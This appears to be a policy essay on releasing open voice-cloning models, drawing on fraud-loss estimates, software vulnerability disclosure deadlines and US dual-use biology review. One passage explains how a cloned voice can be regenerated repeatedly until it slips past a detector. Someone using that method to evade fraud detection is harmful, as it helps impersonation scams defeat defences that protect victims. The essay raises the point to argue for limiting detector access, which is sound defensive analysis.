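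A voice clone can still determine whether a fraud succeeds. The chairman of Fideuram might have ignored the WhatsApp message without a call in a lawyer's voice. But it is unclear from the sources how well he knew the lawyer, and an unfamiliar voice with a plausible story might also have convinced him. This makes it hard to decide how much of a loss to attribute to the clone.

### Estimating the uplift

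The quantity that matters for open models is their uplift:

uplift = losses with open models − losses without them

This is the marginal-risk comparison applied to fraud, with all open models taken together. Since no one can observe a world without open models, the uplift has to come from an estimate:

uplift ≈ AI-related losses × share with a cloned voice or face × share of those made with open models × share that would not have happened otherwise

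The FBI's $893 million can serve as the first number. There are no reliable figures for the other three, so the following values are assumptions chosen only to show how the calculation works:

- Half of the losses involved a cloned voice or face, and the rest involved chatbots, generated documents or no AI at all.
- Criminals made half of those clones with open models.
- A fifth of the losses from those frauds would not have happened without open models. In the other cases, the criminals would have succeeded in another way.

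The result is

$893 million × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 ≈ $45 million a year.

That is about 0.2% of all losses reported to the FBI in 2025. If true losses are five times the reported losses, the uplift is about $223 million.

The last share is of the money lost, not the number of frauds. If a criminal would have stolen $40,000 with an ordinary phone call but stole $50,000 with a cloned voice, a fifth of the loss is due to the clone, even though the fraud would have happened anyway.

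### Which assumption matters most

Because the shares are multiplied together, doubling any one of them doubles the result, so the assumption we know least about matters most. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others fixed. The ranges are also guesses, but they give an idea of how uncertain each assumption is.

| Assumption | Low value | High value | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
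| Share with a cloned voice or face | 0.25 | 0.75 | $22 million to $67 million |
| Share made with open models | 0.1 | 0.8 | $9 million to $71 million |
| True AI-related losses compared with the FBI's figure | half | five times | $22 million to $223 million |
| Share that would not have happened otherwise | 0.02 | 0.6 | $4 million to $134 million |

The share of fraud that would not have happened without open models has the widest range relative to its size, with a highest value 30 times its lowest. People who think nearly every fraudster would switch to a closed service will choose a value near the bottom, while those who think many would give up or be much less convincing will choose one near the top. The two groups can therefore disagree about open models even if they accept the same fraud statistics.

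Open models add about $220,000 a year in impersonation fraud if all four assumptions take their low values, and about $1.6 billion if all four take their high values. The low figure would hardly justify any restriction on useful software, while the high one would be a strong reason to look for a restriction that works. Existing data do not rule out either extreme, though it would be surprising if all four assumptions were wrong in the same direction.

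The share of theft with open models that would not have happened without them also depends on closed services, which makes the uplift harder to interpret. Suppose that without open models, criminals would still steal $60 of every $100 by using closed services and $20 by ordinary impersonation, but would fail to steal the remaining $20. The share is then 0.2, as in the calculation above.

Strict consent checks on closed services would make open models more valuable to criminals, even if the open models did not change, because the alternatives would be worse. If the checks let criminals steal only $20 of that $60 with closed services, they might steal half of the other $40 by ordinary impersonation and fail to steal the rest. Without open models, they would then fail to steal $40 of every $100 instead of $20, so the share would double to 0.4 and the uplift would rise from $45 million to $89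 million.

Weak safeguards at closed services can thus make open models look harmless. A regulator who considered restrictions on open models and stricter checks at closed services separately might reject both, because criminals could switch from one kind of model to the other. Doing both could prevent more fraud than the two separate estimates suggest, but only if the regulator could keep open models away from criminals.

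The $45 million is an estimate of the losses that all open models add each year. Withholding one new model would prevent only the losses that criminals could not cause with the models people have already downloaded. If the new model would add 5% to the total, withholding it would save about $2 million a year on these assumptions. The saving could be larger for a model that does something new, such as cloning voices in a language that earlier open models handled badly.

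The calculation leaves out the distress of victims, the cost of extra security checks, and access to computer networks that criminals have gained but not yet exploited. It also leaves out the benefits of open models, including any reduction in fraud from banks using them to train their detectors.

### Data that would narrow the range

The estimate of the share that involved a cloned voice or face would be the easiest to improve. The FBI could ask people who mention AI in their complaints what they think was artificial: a voice, a live video, a recorded video, written messages or something else. It could also ask whether the criminals had merely advertised an AI product. Victims would still make mistakes, but their answers would separate scams that sell a fake AI trading robot from scams that use AI to impersonate a chief executive.

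To estimate the share of fakes made with open models, investigators need to examine the criminals' equipment or the recordings. Police who seize a computer could record which voice and face programs are on it. Prosecutors could name the type of tool in court documents while withholding details that would help other criminals.

Banks and police forces could also send recordings of confirmed frauds to the main closed services, which could compare them with their logs and check for their watermarks. A match would show that the recording came from a closed service. Finding no match would be weaker evidence, because the provider may have deleted its logs or the criminals may have used a small service that the banks and police did not contact. With a random sample of 500 recordings, the margin of error from sampling alone would be about four percentage points, much narrower than the current range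 of guesses. But a random sample would be difficult to get because most victims do not record their calls.

The share of impersonation fraud that would not have happened without open models is the hardest to measure, but experiments could help. Companies already test their employees with fake phishing emails. With the consent of the executives whose voices are cloned, a company could make similar test calls, some in a cloned voice the employee knows and others in a stranger's voice with the same story. It would count how many employees begin a payment after each kind of call, and stop the payments before any money leaves.

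Suppose that 12% of employees begin a payment after hearing the clone and 9% after hearing the stranger. If a stranger's voice is the criminals' only alternative, a quarter of the losses would not have happened without the clone, because 1 − 9/12 = 0.25. The researchers would need about 1,600 employees in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, which is feasible for a large company or a group of smaller ones. The share due to open models would be lower, since some criminals would use a closed service to make the clone.

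Experiments like this measure the effect of a clone on one call, but open models might also change how many calls criminals make. Researchers could study that by comparing languages, because open voice models reach different languages at different times. If distress scams rise in a language soon after it gets its first good open model, but not in similar languages without one, the model is a likely cause. The comparison would be more convincing if closed services had already offered cloning in all of those languages, because otherwise the arrival of a closed service could explain the increase.

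## What software exploit disclosure shows about giving defenders time

Security researchers who find a flaw in software face a choice much like that of a developer with a new voice model. Publishing the flaw helps the engineers who repair it and the companies that run the software, but it also helps criminals who want to break in. Researchers eventually settled on a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maker privately and publishes the flaw after a fix or a deadline.

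OpenAI borrowed from this practice when it staged the release of GPT-2, calling it an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) reports that one of the Brown University students who replicated GPT-2 objected that software researchers often hold a flaw back for only about a month, while OpenAI was delaying for several.

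### Why researchers set deadlines

Some researchers used to publish flaws as soon as they found them. They argued that attackers might already know about a flaw, that users couldn't protect themselves from one they hadn't heard of, and that embarrassment made companies fix flaws faster. Software makers preferred to keep flaws secret until they had a fix, because publishing a flaw might reveal it to criminals who would never have found it themselves.

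Google's security researchers tried secrecy for more than ten years and let each maker decide when to publish. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used products, describes the results as disappointing. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, while evidence grew that attackers were finding the same flaws. The team therefore set a fixed deadline. Until November 2026, its procedure worked like this:

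1. The team sent the maker a private report with full technical details and a deadline 90 days away.
2. From July 2025, it also published a notice within about a week. The notice named the maker and the product and gave the dates of the report and the deadline, but said nothing about how the flaw worked.
3. If the maker released a fix within the 90 days, the team waited another 30 days for users to install it and then published the details.
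4. If the maker had no fix by day 90, the team published anyway, unless the maker promised one within the next 14 days.

For flaws that criminals were already exploiting, the deadline was seven days.

The early notice was meant for companies that build products from other companies' parts. A phone manufacturer, for example, may use a chip whose maker has already fixed a flaw, but the phone stays vulnerable until the manufacturer passes the fix on to its customers. Willis, who led Project Zero at the time, hoped the notice would prompt such companies to ask for the fix sooner, and called it "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) liked the extra pressure on makers but worried that a notice with no indication of severity could cause needless panic. He also pointed out that Google benefits when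 people lose confidence in its competitors' products.

As of 29 July 2025, Project Zero had reported 1,927 flaws since February 2015, when it began to allow extensions. Makers fixed 1,629 of them (84.5%) within 90 days and another 238 within the 14-day extension, bringing the total to 96.9%. The team published the remaining 60 flaws before users had a fix.

The record shows that 90 days was a realistic target, but not how much the deadline sped up repairs, because Project Zero had no comparison group of similar flaws reported without a deadline. The team mentions one maker that became 40% faster over seven years and another that doubled how often it issued security updates, but both might have improved anyway. The team also says that some makers put its reports ahead of those from researchers who set no deadline, so part of the improvement may have come from delaying other repairs.

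### How AI strained the deadlines in 2026

A 90-day disclosure deadline makes sense if two people rarely find the same flaw at about the same time, and if software makers can fix flaws as fast as researchers report them. In 2026, AI weakened both assumptions. Silvanovich (2026) writes in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and that attackers are now more likely to find the same flaws. Attackers can also use AI to work out a flaw from its fix, so quickly that Silvanovich treats the time between a fix and an attack as zero.

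Repairs have not kept up with discoveries in Project Glasswing, through which the AI company Anthropic gives security researchers its strongest models to find flaws in important software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by 2 November the project had produced 37,966 possible flaws, of which Anthropic's public list marked 217 as fixed. That is 0.6%, a harsh comparison because most of the possible flaws had not reached anyone who could fix them. Of the roughly 5,100 listed flaws that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, about 4% were fixed. *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a later count of 629 confirmed fixes out of 5,087 flaws, or about 12%.

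Part of the delay comes from people having to check what the models find. By October, Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of the more than 29,000 possible flaws it had found, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). It had also begun sending unchecked findings to maintainers who asked for them. Poireault reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a program that many other programs use to transfer data, received 45 reports and analysed 34. Of those 34, 19 were not security flaws and six were confirmed as minor.

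The backlog has led to few known attacks so far. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traces 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic and finds evidence of attacks on only two. But attacks can take time to discover, and most of Anthropic's findings are still private.

Both organisations responded by shortening their deadlines. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced the company's new rules on 16 November, three days after Project Zero changed its own.

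| | Time before publication | Time for users to install a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, old rule | 90 days | 30 days after the fix |
| Project Zero, new rule | 90 days, then 60 from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028 | Whatever remains before the deadline |
| Anthropic, old rule | 90 days | 45 days after the fix |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others | 30 days after the fix |

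Project Zero's new rule is simpler than the old one. The team now publishes on day 90 whether a maker fixes a flaw on day 47 or takes the full 90 days. Under the old rule, it would have published on day 77 in the first case and day 120 in the second. The new rule therefore rewards makers who finish early, and the team no longer has to argue with them about whether a flaw is really fixed.

The two organisations disagree about the value of keeping a flaw's details secret after a fix. Silvanovich thinks secrecy gives users a false sense of safety, because attackers can study the fix. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* keeps a 30-day wait to give users time to install the fix before detailed attack instructions are public. Silvanovich's argument is persuasive when attackers are skilled and have good AI models, but Anthropic's wait may still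 help against people who would only copy a published method.

A shorter disclosure deadline doesn't give software makers more engineers to fix flaws. Makers told Project Zero that cutting its deadline immediately could expose users to unfixed flaws, and that a maker who saw no chance of meeting the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero is therefore reducing its deadline gradually. Anthropic gave maintainers 30 more days to act on serious reports that were already more than 90 days old. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) notes that those flaws had already outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of an article by Melissa Hathaway, who calls for governments, software makers and infrastructure operators to coordinate repairs, and for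 investment in automated repair.

### A warning that withholds the method

Some weaknesses have no single owner who can fix them. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had independently found mathematical flaws in encryption methods that internet security relies on. A software update cannot fix these flaws, so organisations that use the affected methods have to switch to different ones. The US standards agency NIST has already published suitable replacements that do not share the flaws and are designed to withstand future quantum computers.

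The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. On 2 December the government urged organisations to adopt the new standards sooner, and eight technology companies supported the request in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the affected algorithms. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, and have set no date for publishing them.

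Such a warning can work without the details because defenders don't need them. An organisation that adopts the new standards is protected whichever of the old methods turns out to be weak. But most people can't see the research, so they have to take the companies' word for how serious the problem is. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) took this as a strong sign that no collapse of encryption was imminent.

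The developer of a voice model could give a similar warning before sharing anything. When OpenAI announced Voice Engine, it advised banks to stop accepting a familiar voice as proof of identity, which a bank can do without hearing the new model.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against assuming that the lessons of software security apply to their own field. They propose comparing how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have found the same knowledge anyway or couldn't use it. Defenders gain a lot if they didn't know about the danger, if many people can work on a solution, if a good solution exists, and if it can cheaply reach everyone who needs it.

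Giving defenders time works well for software flaws because the maker can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to people who have never heard of the problem. It works less well for locks. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a weakness in master-key systems, in which one key opens every door in a building. Owners could fix the problem only by replacing the locks with a less convenient kind, building by building, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

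Voice cloning is more like the lock case than the software case, because no update can remove the weakness it exploits. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss a case in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, taking advantage of the fact that people recognise each other by voice. Most people wouldn't want to stop doing this, because it is useful in the vast majority of calls, which are honest.

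A detector is a poor substitute for a software fix. A fix makes the old attack useless on every computer that installs it, whereas even a good detector leaves the voice model working as before. A detector also protects only the people who run it, so a bank may be safe while a customer's relatives are not. Shevlane and Dafoe add that screening phone calls for cloned voices might require surveillance of private conversations and a lot of computing power, and might produce many false alarms.

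Attackers can also learn from detectors. The team that built Grover, a fake news generator, used a detector to filter its output and found that the articles that passed were harder to detect, unless they then trained the detector on many of them. Someone with an open voice model could similarly regenerate a sentence until a version passes the detector. If a detector catches 90% of clones and its mistakes are independent, 22 attempts give a 90% chance that at least one gets through (1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 0.90). This requires access to the detector, which is a reason not to offer unlimited free checks.

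Another difference is that a flaw report is usually less complete than a released model. Project Zero defends publishing unfixed flaws partly by arguing that each report usually covers only one part of an attack. Anyone skilled enough to supply the rest could probably have attacked without the report. An open voice model like ZONOS3-Mini is a finished tool with sample code, so it can help people with much less skill. But it is also useful to honest people in a way that a software flaw is not, so they lose more when its release is delayed.

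Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They deliberately leave out other benefits of publication, so their conclusion does not justify withholding every such model. The contrast they draw with software has weakened since 2020, when they could assume that makers would fix most flaws quickly. In 2026, AI is finding flaws much faster than people repair them. Software security has become more like voice cloning because defenders cannot respond to everything at once.

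They also reject a common argument for open release. They think a developer who says "someone else will publish this anyway" should ask, "What would I want everyone in the field to decide?" However, one developer cannot decide for the others, and holding back alone may achieve very little. Developers would accept a common waiting period more easily than a common ban, because each would know that the wait was going to end.

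### A fixed head start for detector makers

A developer with a finished voice model could adapt coordinated disclosure as follows:

- On the first day, the developer gives detector makers recordings generated by the model, or access to a hosted copy. The recordings cover many voices and languages, and include some played over real telephone lines, where detectors do much worse.
- Within a week, the developer publishes a notice saying what the model can do, when the weights will come out and how to apply for samples.
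- On day 90, the developer publishes the weights, even if some detectors still miss the model's output.

Recordings of cloned voices are safer to share early than reports of software flaws. Project Zero usually refuses to share its reports early with third parties because it has found that this leads to leaks, slower fixes and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. A leaked recording doesn't let anyone clone another voice, so the developer can give samples to a small bank in Peru or a university in Lagos without the lengthy vetting that limited early access to GPT-2. Hosted access to the model requires more care, since a criminal could use it to make new clones.

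The deadline would put pressure on different people than it does in software. A software maker has a strong reason to meet Project Zero's deadline because missing it brings bad publicity and angry customers. A detector company isn't responsible for someone else's voice model, and may even sell more detectors if clones become a bigger problem. For voice models, a deadline would mainly restrain the developer, who might otherwise keep postponing the release until detection is perfect. Microsoft's promise to keep VibeVoice's code offline until misuse was no longer possible shows how easily a temporary delay can become permanent.

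The fixed date also distinguishes this arrangement from the rule that Knott and colleagues proposed, which would stop the release if no reliable detection tool existed. A head start gives defenders time to prepare, and then the release goes ahead even if no such tool exists. This is better for patients and small companies waiting for the model, but it offers less protection if detection turns out to be impossible.

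The right length for the head start depends on how long defenders take to use the samples. Suppose detector makers need four weeks to retrain and test, and banks need another six weeks to install the update. A 90-day head start would cover those 70 days with 20 to spare, while a 30-day one would end before any bank had the new detector. Willis wanted to shorten a similar delay between chip makers and phone manufacturers. A public notice could help here too, because banks could reserve staff for the update before the detector is ready.

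Security researchers are shortening their disclosure deadlines because others now find the same flaws sooner. Project Zero publishes a flaw's details immediately if another party makes them public. A voice developer could likewise release its model early if a rival publishes an equivalent one.

A developer may occasionally need more time, for example if hosted testing uncovers a serious fraud in progress. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows exceptions when publication would probably cause widespread harm that a delay could help prevent. The team records these exceptions publicly and says it has granted five in 12 years. A voice developer could do the same, giving its reasons and a new date each time, which would make it harder to turn an exception into a permanent ban.

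The public notice also has disadvantages. Announcing a powerful voice model months in advance advertises it and may encourage rivals to publish first, as happened after OpenAI announced GPT-2. Schneier's worry about panic also applies, since a notice that the model "can imitate anyone" would frighten people without helping them. Listing the languages the model supports and recommending call-backs would give banks information they could act on.

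Detector makers could also receive more samples than they can use. Hundreds of image and voice generators already exist, and curl's experience shows how much work it takes to sort through reports of uneven quality. Anthropic tries to agree on a manageable pace before sending many findings to one project, and turns to an outside coordinator when a maintainer doesn't respond. Voice developers could similarly send their samples to a shared collection, whose operators would check them, label them in a standard way and prioritize models that do something new. This would take less work than separate arrangements between each developer and each detector maker. After a model's release, the operators could keep adding samples from its popular modified versions.

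Some developers have tried parts of this arrangement. OpenAI published samples from every size of GPT-2 six months before it released the largest model, though it set no fixed release date. Grover's developers gave the weights of the larger models to researchers who asked by email, then published them several months later. Sharing only samples would have avoided the risk of the weights leaking. Both GPT-2 and Grover generated text, not speech.

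The closest current example is an Anthropic programme in which vetted security professionals test the company's most powerful models with fewer safeguards. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic was expanding the programme. Before releasing a voice model's weights, its developer could offer detector makers similar access through a hosted service, where it could watch for misuse and withdraw access.

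## What oversight of dual-use biology shows about review before publication

Deadlines for disclosing software flaws set when researchers will publish, on the assumption that they eventually will. Governments have been less willing to assume that researchers will publish dual-use work in biology, which is done for good ends but could also help someone cause serious harm. The United States has spent 15 years deciding which experiments on dangerous pathogens need review, who should review them and when. It first tried to decide this after two teams had already finished their experiments.

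### The bird flu papers

In late 2011, the journals *Science* and *Nature* each had a paper about H5N1 bird flu awaiting publication. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered it so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study how flu spreads among humans.

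The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed both papers. In December 2011 it voted unanimously against publishing either in full, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts. The board wanted the journals to report the main finding but leave out the details others would need to repeat the work. The board had no legal power to make them do so, according to Epstein (2025) in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

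Organisations could act on the encryption warning of December 2026 without knowing the details. But health officials who monitor flu in birds need to know which mutations to look for, so somebody would have had to decide who could see the full papers and get the details to those people around the world. *One Study, Two Paths* quotes board member Ken Berns as saying that there was no good international mechanism for this and that no agency was willing to take it on.

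In February 2012, after a meeting at the World Health Organization, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The board met again in late March to consider revised versions. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further corrections. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term and could help countries watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding them might damage international cooperation. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper could enable misuse immediately, and doubted that it would help existing flu monitoring much. Both papers appeared in 2012.

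The board reversed its decision after the researchers clarified their results, so the reversal doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong. But the board was trying to control results that two research teams and two journals already had. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* notes that there was no precedent for withholding publicly funded results after scientists had submitted them. Editing the papers also couldn't have prevented an accident with the altered viruses, which already existed. The board concluded that reviewers should identify such problems early in a project, not when a manuscript is ready.

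### The American rules from 2012 to 2026

The NSABB had proposed a system of earlier review in 2007 and was still waiting for the government's response when the bird flu dispute began, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*. The rules that followed often use the term "gain-of-function research", which in its broad sense covers any experiment that gives an organism a new or stronger trait. Governments worry about the narrower set of experiments that could make a pathogen deadlier or help it spread.

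| Date | What the government did | Research covered |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Told agencies to review the risks of work they fund | Work with any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins that could have any of seven listed effects |
| September 2014 | Gave universities and other institutions their own duty to review | The same lists |
| 2017 | Added a review above the level of the funding agency | Work with pathogens that scientists have enhanced and that could cause a pandemic |
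| May 2024 | Merged the two systems, from 6 May 2025 | Both kinds of work, with a broader scope |
| May 2025 | Ordered a replacement and a pause in funding | "Dangerous gain-of-function research" |
| July 2026 | Barred federal funding for the most dangerous work | Work with any biological agent that could have serious consequences for society |

The 2017 review grew out of a 2013 framework for research on H5N1, which set seven conditions for funding. One was that the altered virus could also arise through natural evolution, and another was that no safer method could answer the same question. Epstein calls the first the "No Blue Sky" principle: making a pathogen that would almost certainly never appear in nature creates a danger without preparing anyone for a real one. Epstein criticises the 2024 policy for dropping this condition.

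Other experts liked the 2024 policy better. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter controls, gave it an A minus but complained that the public would learn too little about the reviews. People who would have to apply the policy were less happy. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) describes a two-day workshop where 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers supported the policy's aims but found its terms poorly defined. One participant said that staff "literally don't know how to apply this".

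On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy on dual-use biology research was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it. Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadline had passed without a new policy, and the replacement came more than ten months late. In the meantime, the Congressional Research Service could not say whether the older rules still applied to research that the 2024 policy would have covered.

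### How review works under the 2026 policy

The United States Government (2026) released its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* on 28 July. It bars federal funding for work that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. These include making a pathogen more harmful, helping it spread, weakening vaccine protection, and recreating an extinct pathogen. The policy also bars funding for life-science research in countries of concern, or abroad with institutions or people of concern.

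If a project only might produce one of the seven outcomes, it can still get money after a review:

1. The scientist states in writing, before applying, whether the project could fall under the policy.
2. If it could, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the university or company write a first analysis of the risks and benefits.
3. If a federal agency is interested in funding the project, they write a full assessment and a plan to keep the work out of the barred category.
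4. A single outside body, serving all federal agencies, reviews the plan and makes a recommendation, if possible within 90 days. It must publish its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest.
5. The agency decides. If it funds the work, the committee checks the project at least once a year. A scientist whose work may have entered the barred category must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours.

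The outside body can also audit up to a quarter of scientists' statements that their work raises no concern. Scientists or institutions that break the rules can lose their current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Baer (2026), in *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects*, warns that false statements could also lead to claims under the law against defrauding the government.

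Moving from a list to a judgement of risk closes a gap, since a dangerous experiment with an unlisted pathogen could escape the 2012 and 2014 policies. But a scientist could check a list in minutes, whereas the new policy requires them to decide whether a project has a "substantial risk" of a barred outcome, which rules out funding, or only the "potential" for one, which leads to a review. The policy defines potential as a likelihood that experts would consider more than trivial, and two experts could easily disagree about that.

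The policy takes effect in stages. Under Baer's timeline, the outside body must be set up by 18 October 2026, the agencies must issue guidance by 17 November, and universities must set up their committees by 16 January 2027. Another passage of the policy allows the agencies 180 days for their guidance, which would also mean January. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November as the planned start. The 2025 funding pause continues until both the guidance and the outside body are in place.

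The ban does not cover purely computational work, including the development of AI models that design organisms, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. The rules apply once someone proposes to make the organism. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that in the month before the policy's release, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter asking lawmakers to require screening and record-keeping for online orders of synthetic DNA. Both approaches apply controls when a digital design is to be turned into something physical.

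### The arguments over the new policy

Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main medical research agency, argues that some experiments are too risky for anyone to pursue. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), he called the policy the first explicit ban on dangerous gain-of-function research. Supporters also welcome the outside body, which the government's summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, presents as a way to get impartial reviews and restore public trust. The summary also says one clear standard will replace several complicated ones.

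Critics doubt that the standard is clear. Lipsitch thinks officials could apply it too permissively or too restrictively. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* also quotes the immunologist Gigi Gronvall, who believes the policy is meant to discourage all kinds of research on infectious diseases. The American Society for Microbiology says the policy will make the country less able to respond to outbreaks, and would prefer investment in safer laboratories and better training.

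The funding pause partly supports the complaint about breadth. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that the pause stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The new policy applies only to work that could seriously harm society, so many of these projects may be able to resume, but the scientists have to wait until the agencies explain how they will apply that condition.

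### How well review has worked

GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, found that since 2018 NIH had sent only four projects to its parent department for the highest level of review. Three went ahead after changes or after the researchers removed some of the work, and the fourth got no funding. Over much of the same period, NIH supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving pathogens and toxins on the dual-use list.

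Those numbers do not show that the review missed hundreds of dangerous projects, because the department reviewed only work with enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and much research on listed pathogens doesn't enhance them. Researchers can also drop the worrying part of a proposal to avoid the extra review, and some may never have applied. But GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) had warned that unclear rules might let some risky research escape review. When scientists and funding agencies decide which projects need a review, a low number of reviews could mean that they are careful or that they are not looking hard enough.

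The department publishes little about its decisions, so outsiders can't easily examine them. GAO recommended that it regularly publish the outcomes of its reviews, the steps researchers took to reduce the risks, and the number of higher-risk projects it supports. The department neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendation.

It is even harder to tell whether review has prevented an accident. None of the publications GAO examined identified an outbreak that had definitely come from this kind of research. A few raised the possibility that COVID-19 had, and one of the eight experts GAO interviewed was convinced of it. If the chance of a disastrous accident were 1 in 500 each year without review and 1 in 1,000 with it, the chance of seeing no accident over 14 years would be about 97% without review and 99% with it. Fourteen years without an accident would therefore be very weak evidence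 that review had halved the risk.

The experts also disagreed about the benefits of the research. Seven of the eight said it had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but only four thought it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. Regulators therefore have to weigh a small, uncertain chance of catastrophe against disputed benefits.

Privately funded research is the largest gap in oversight. The earlier policies covered only federally funded work, and the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that no overarching federal law covers the rest. The main exception is a programme that controls who may possess, use or transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. Some participants in the workshop that Gillum and colleagues describe feared that research would move to places with weaker rules.

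The 2026 policy extends limited oversight to privately funded research of the same kind. A university that receives federal life-science money must look for such work and report it every year, although the funding ban does not apply to it. The government encourages but does not require companies that take no federal money to follow similar procedures. According to the policy, stopping all such research would require new legislation.

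### Where the comparison with open generators fails

Withdrawing federal money is a serious threat to a university virologist, but not to Zyphra or Microsoft, which released voice models without needing a grant. Pathogen research also needs secure laboratories, trained staff and materials that governments can track, but a small company can train a voice model on rented computers, and anyone can copy the finished weights.

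A published flu paper is less immediately useful to a criminal than an open voice model. The NSABB's majority accepted publication partly because the data were "not immediately enabling". A reader would still have needed a laboratory and considerable skill, while someone using an open voice model needs neither. By the board's test, a paper describing a new voice-cloning method would usually be acceptable, but releasing the working weights would need more thought.

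Voice cloning also has no later step like the DNA order, where a supplier could check what the user is making. A cloned recording is ready to use as soon as the model generates it. The nearest equivalent is the payment, which a bank can delay or refuse, but by then the criminal is already talking to the victim.

The harms differ in ways that favour a lighter rule for generators. A single escaped virus could kill millions of people, so many scientists accept strict controls without proof that an accident has ever happened. Impersonation fraud causes many separate losses, mostly far smaller, and banks can recover some of the money. Fraud is also common enough that changes in its frequency can be measured. If a country recorded 1,000 frauds with cloned voices one year and 800 the next, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Regulators could therefore try a modest rule and adjust it based on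 the results, which would be reckless with a pandemic virus. They would first need much better records of which frauds involve cloned voices.

Helping a pathogen evade detection is one of the seven outcomes in the biology policy, but a project that risks this falls under the ban only if it could also have serious consequences for society. A similar rule for generators would require someone to explain what harm the undetected output could do.

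### Which features could carry over

The bird flu dispute is a good argument for reviewing a voice model before training. Some safeguards are much easier to include at that stage, such as a watermark in the weights or a design with fixed voices. Cloning was part of ZONOS3-Mini's training, so Zyphra had committed to it long before anyone could ask whether to publish the weights. A reviewer who arrives after training can do little except recommend release, delay or the removal of a feature. In biology, three of the four projects that reached the department went ahead in an altered form, so early review need not mean a ban.

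But a developer cannot know before training how convincing the clones will be, so it would need a second check before release. Biologists face the same uncertainty, so the 2026 policy requires them to reassess their work continually and stop if the results are more dangerous than expected.

The trigger for such a review should be narrower than the one in the biology policy. A rule covering any new model that can imitate a particular person's voice or face from a short sample would be clearer than one covering models that "could cause serious harm", because a developer can test for that kind of imitation in an afternoon. The vaguer rule would leave developers as confused as the biosafety officers were in 2024.

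An outside judge would help because a company that has paid to train a model wants it to succeed, just as an agency in biology wants a project it has chosen to succeed. But biology's reviewers handled only four projects in more than seven years, and there are far more generators than that. If 200 new models a year each needed 30 working days of expert time, review would take about 27 full-time staff, not counting the thousands of modified versions. Outside review is therefore realistic only for original models that do something new.

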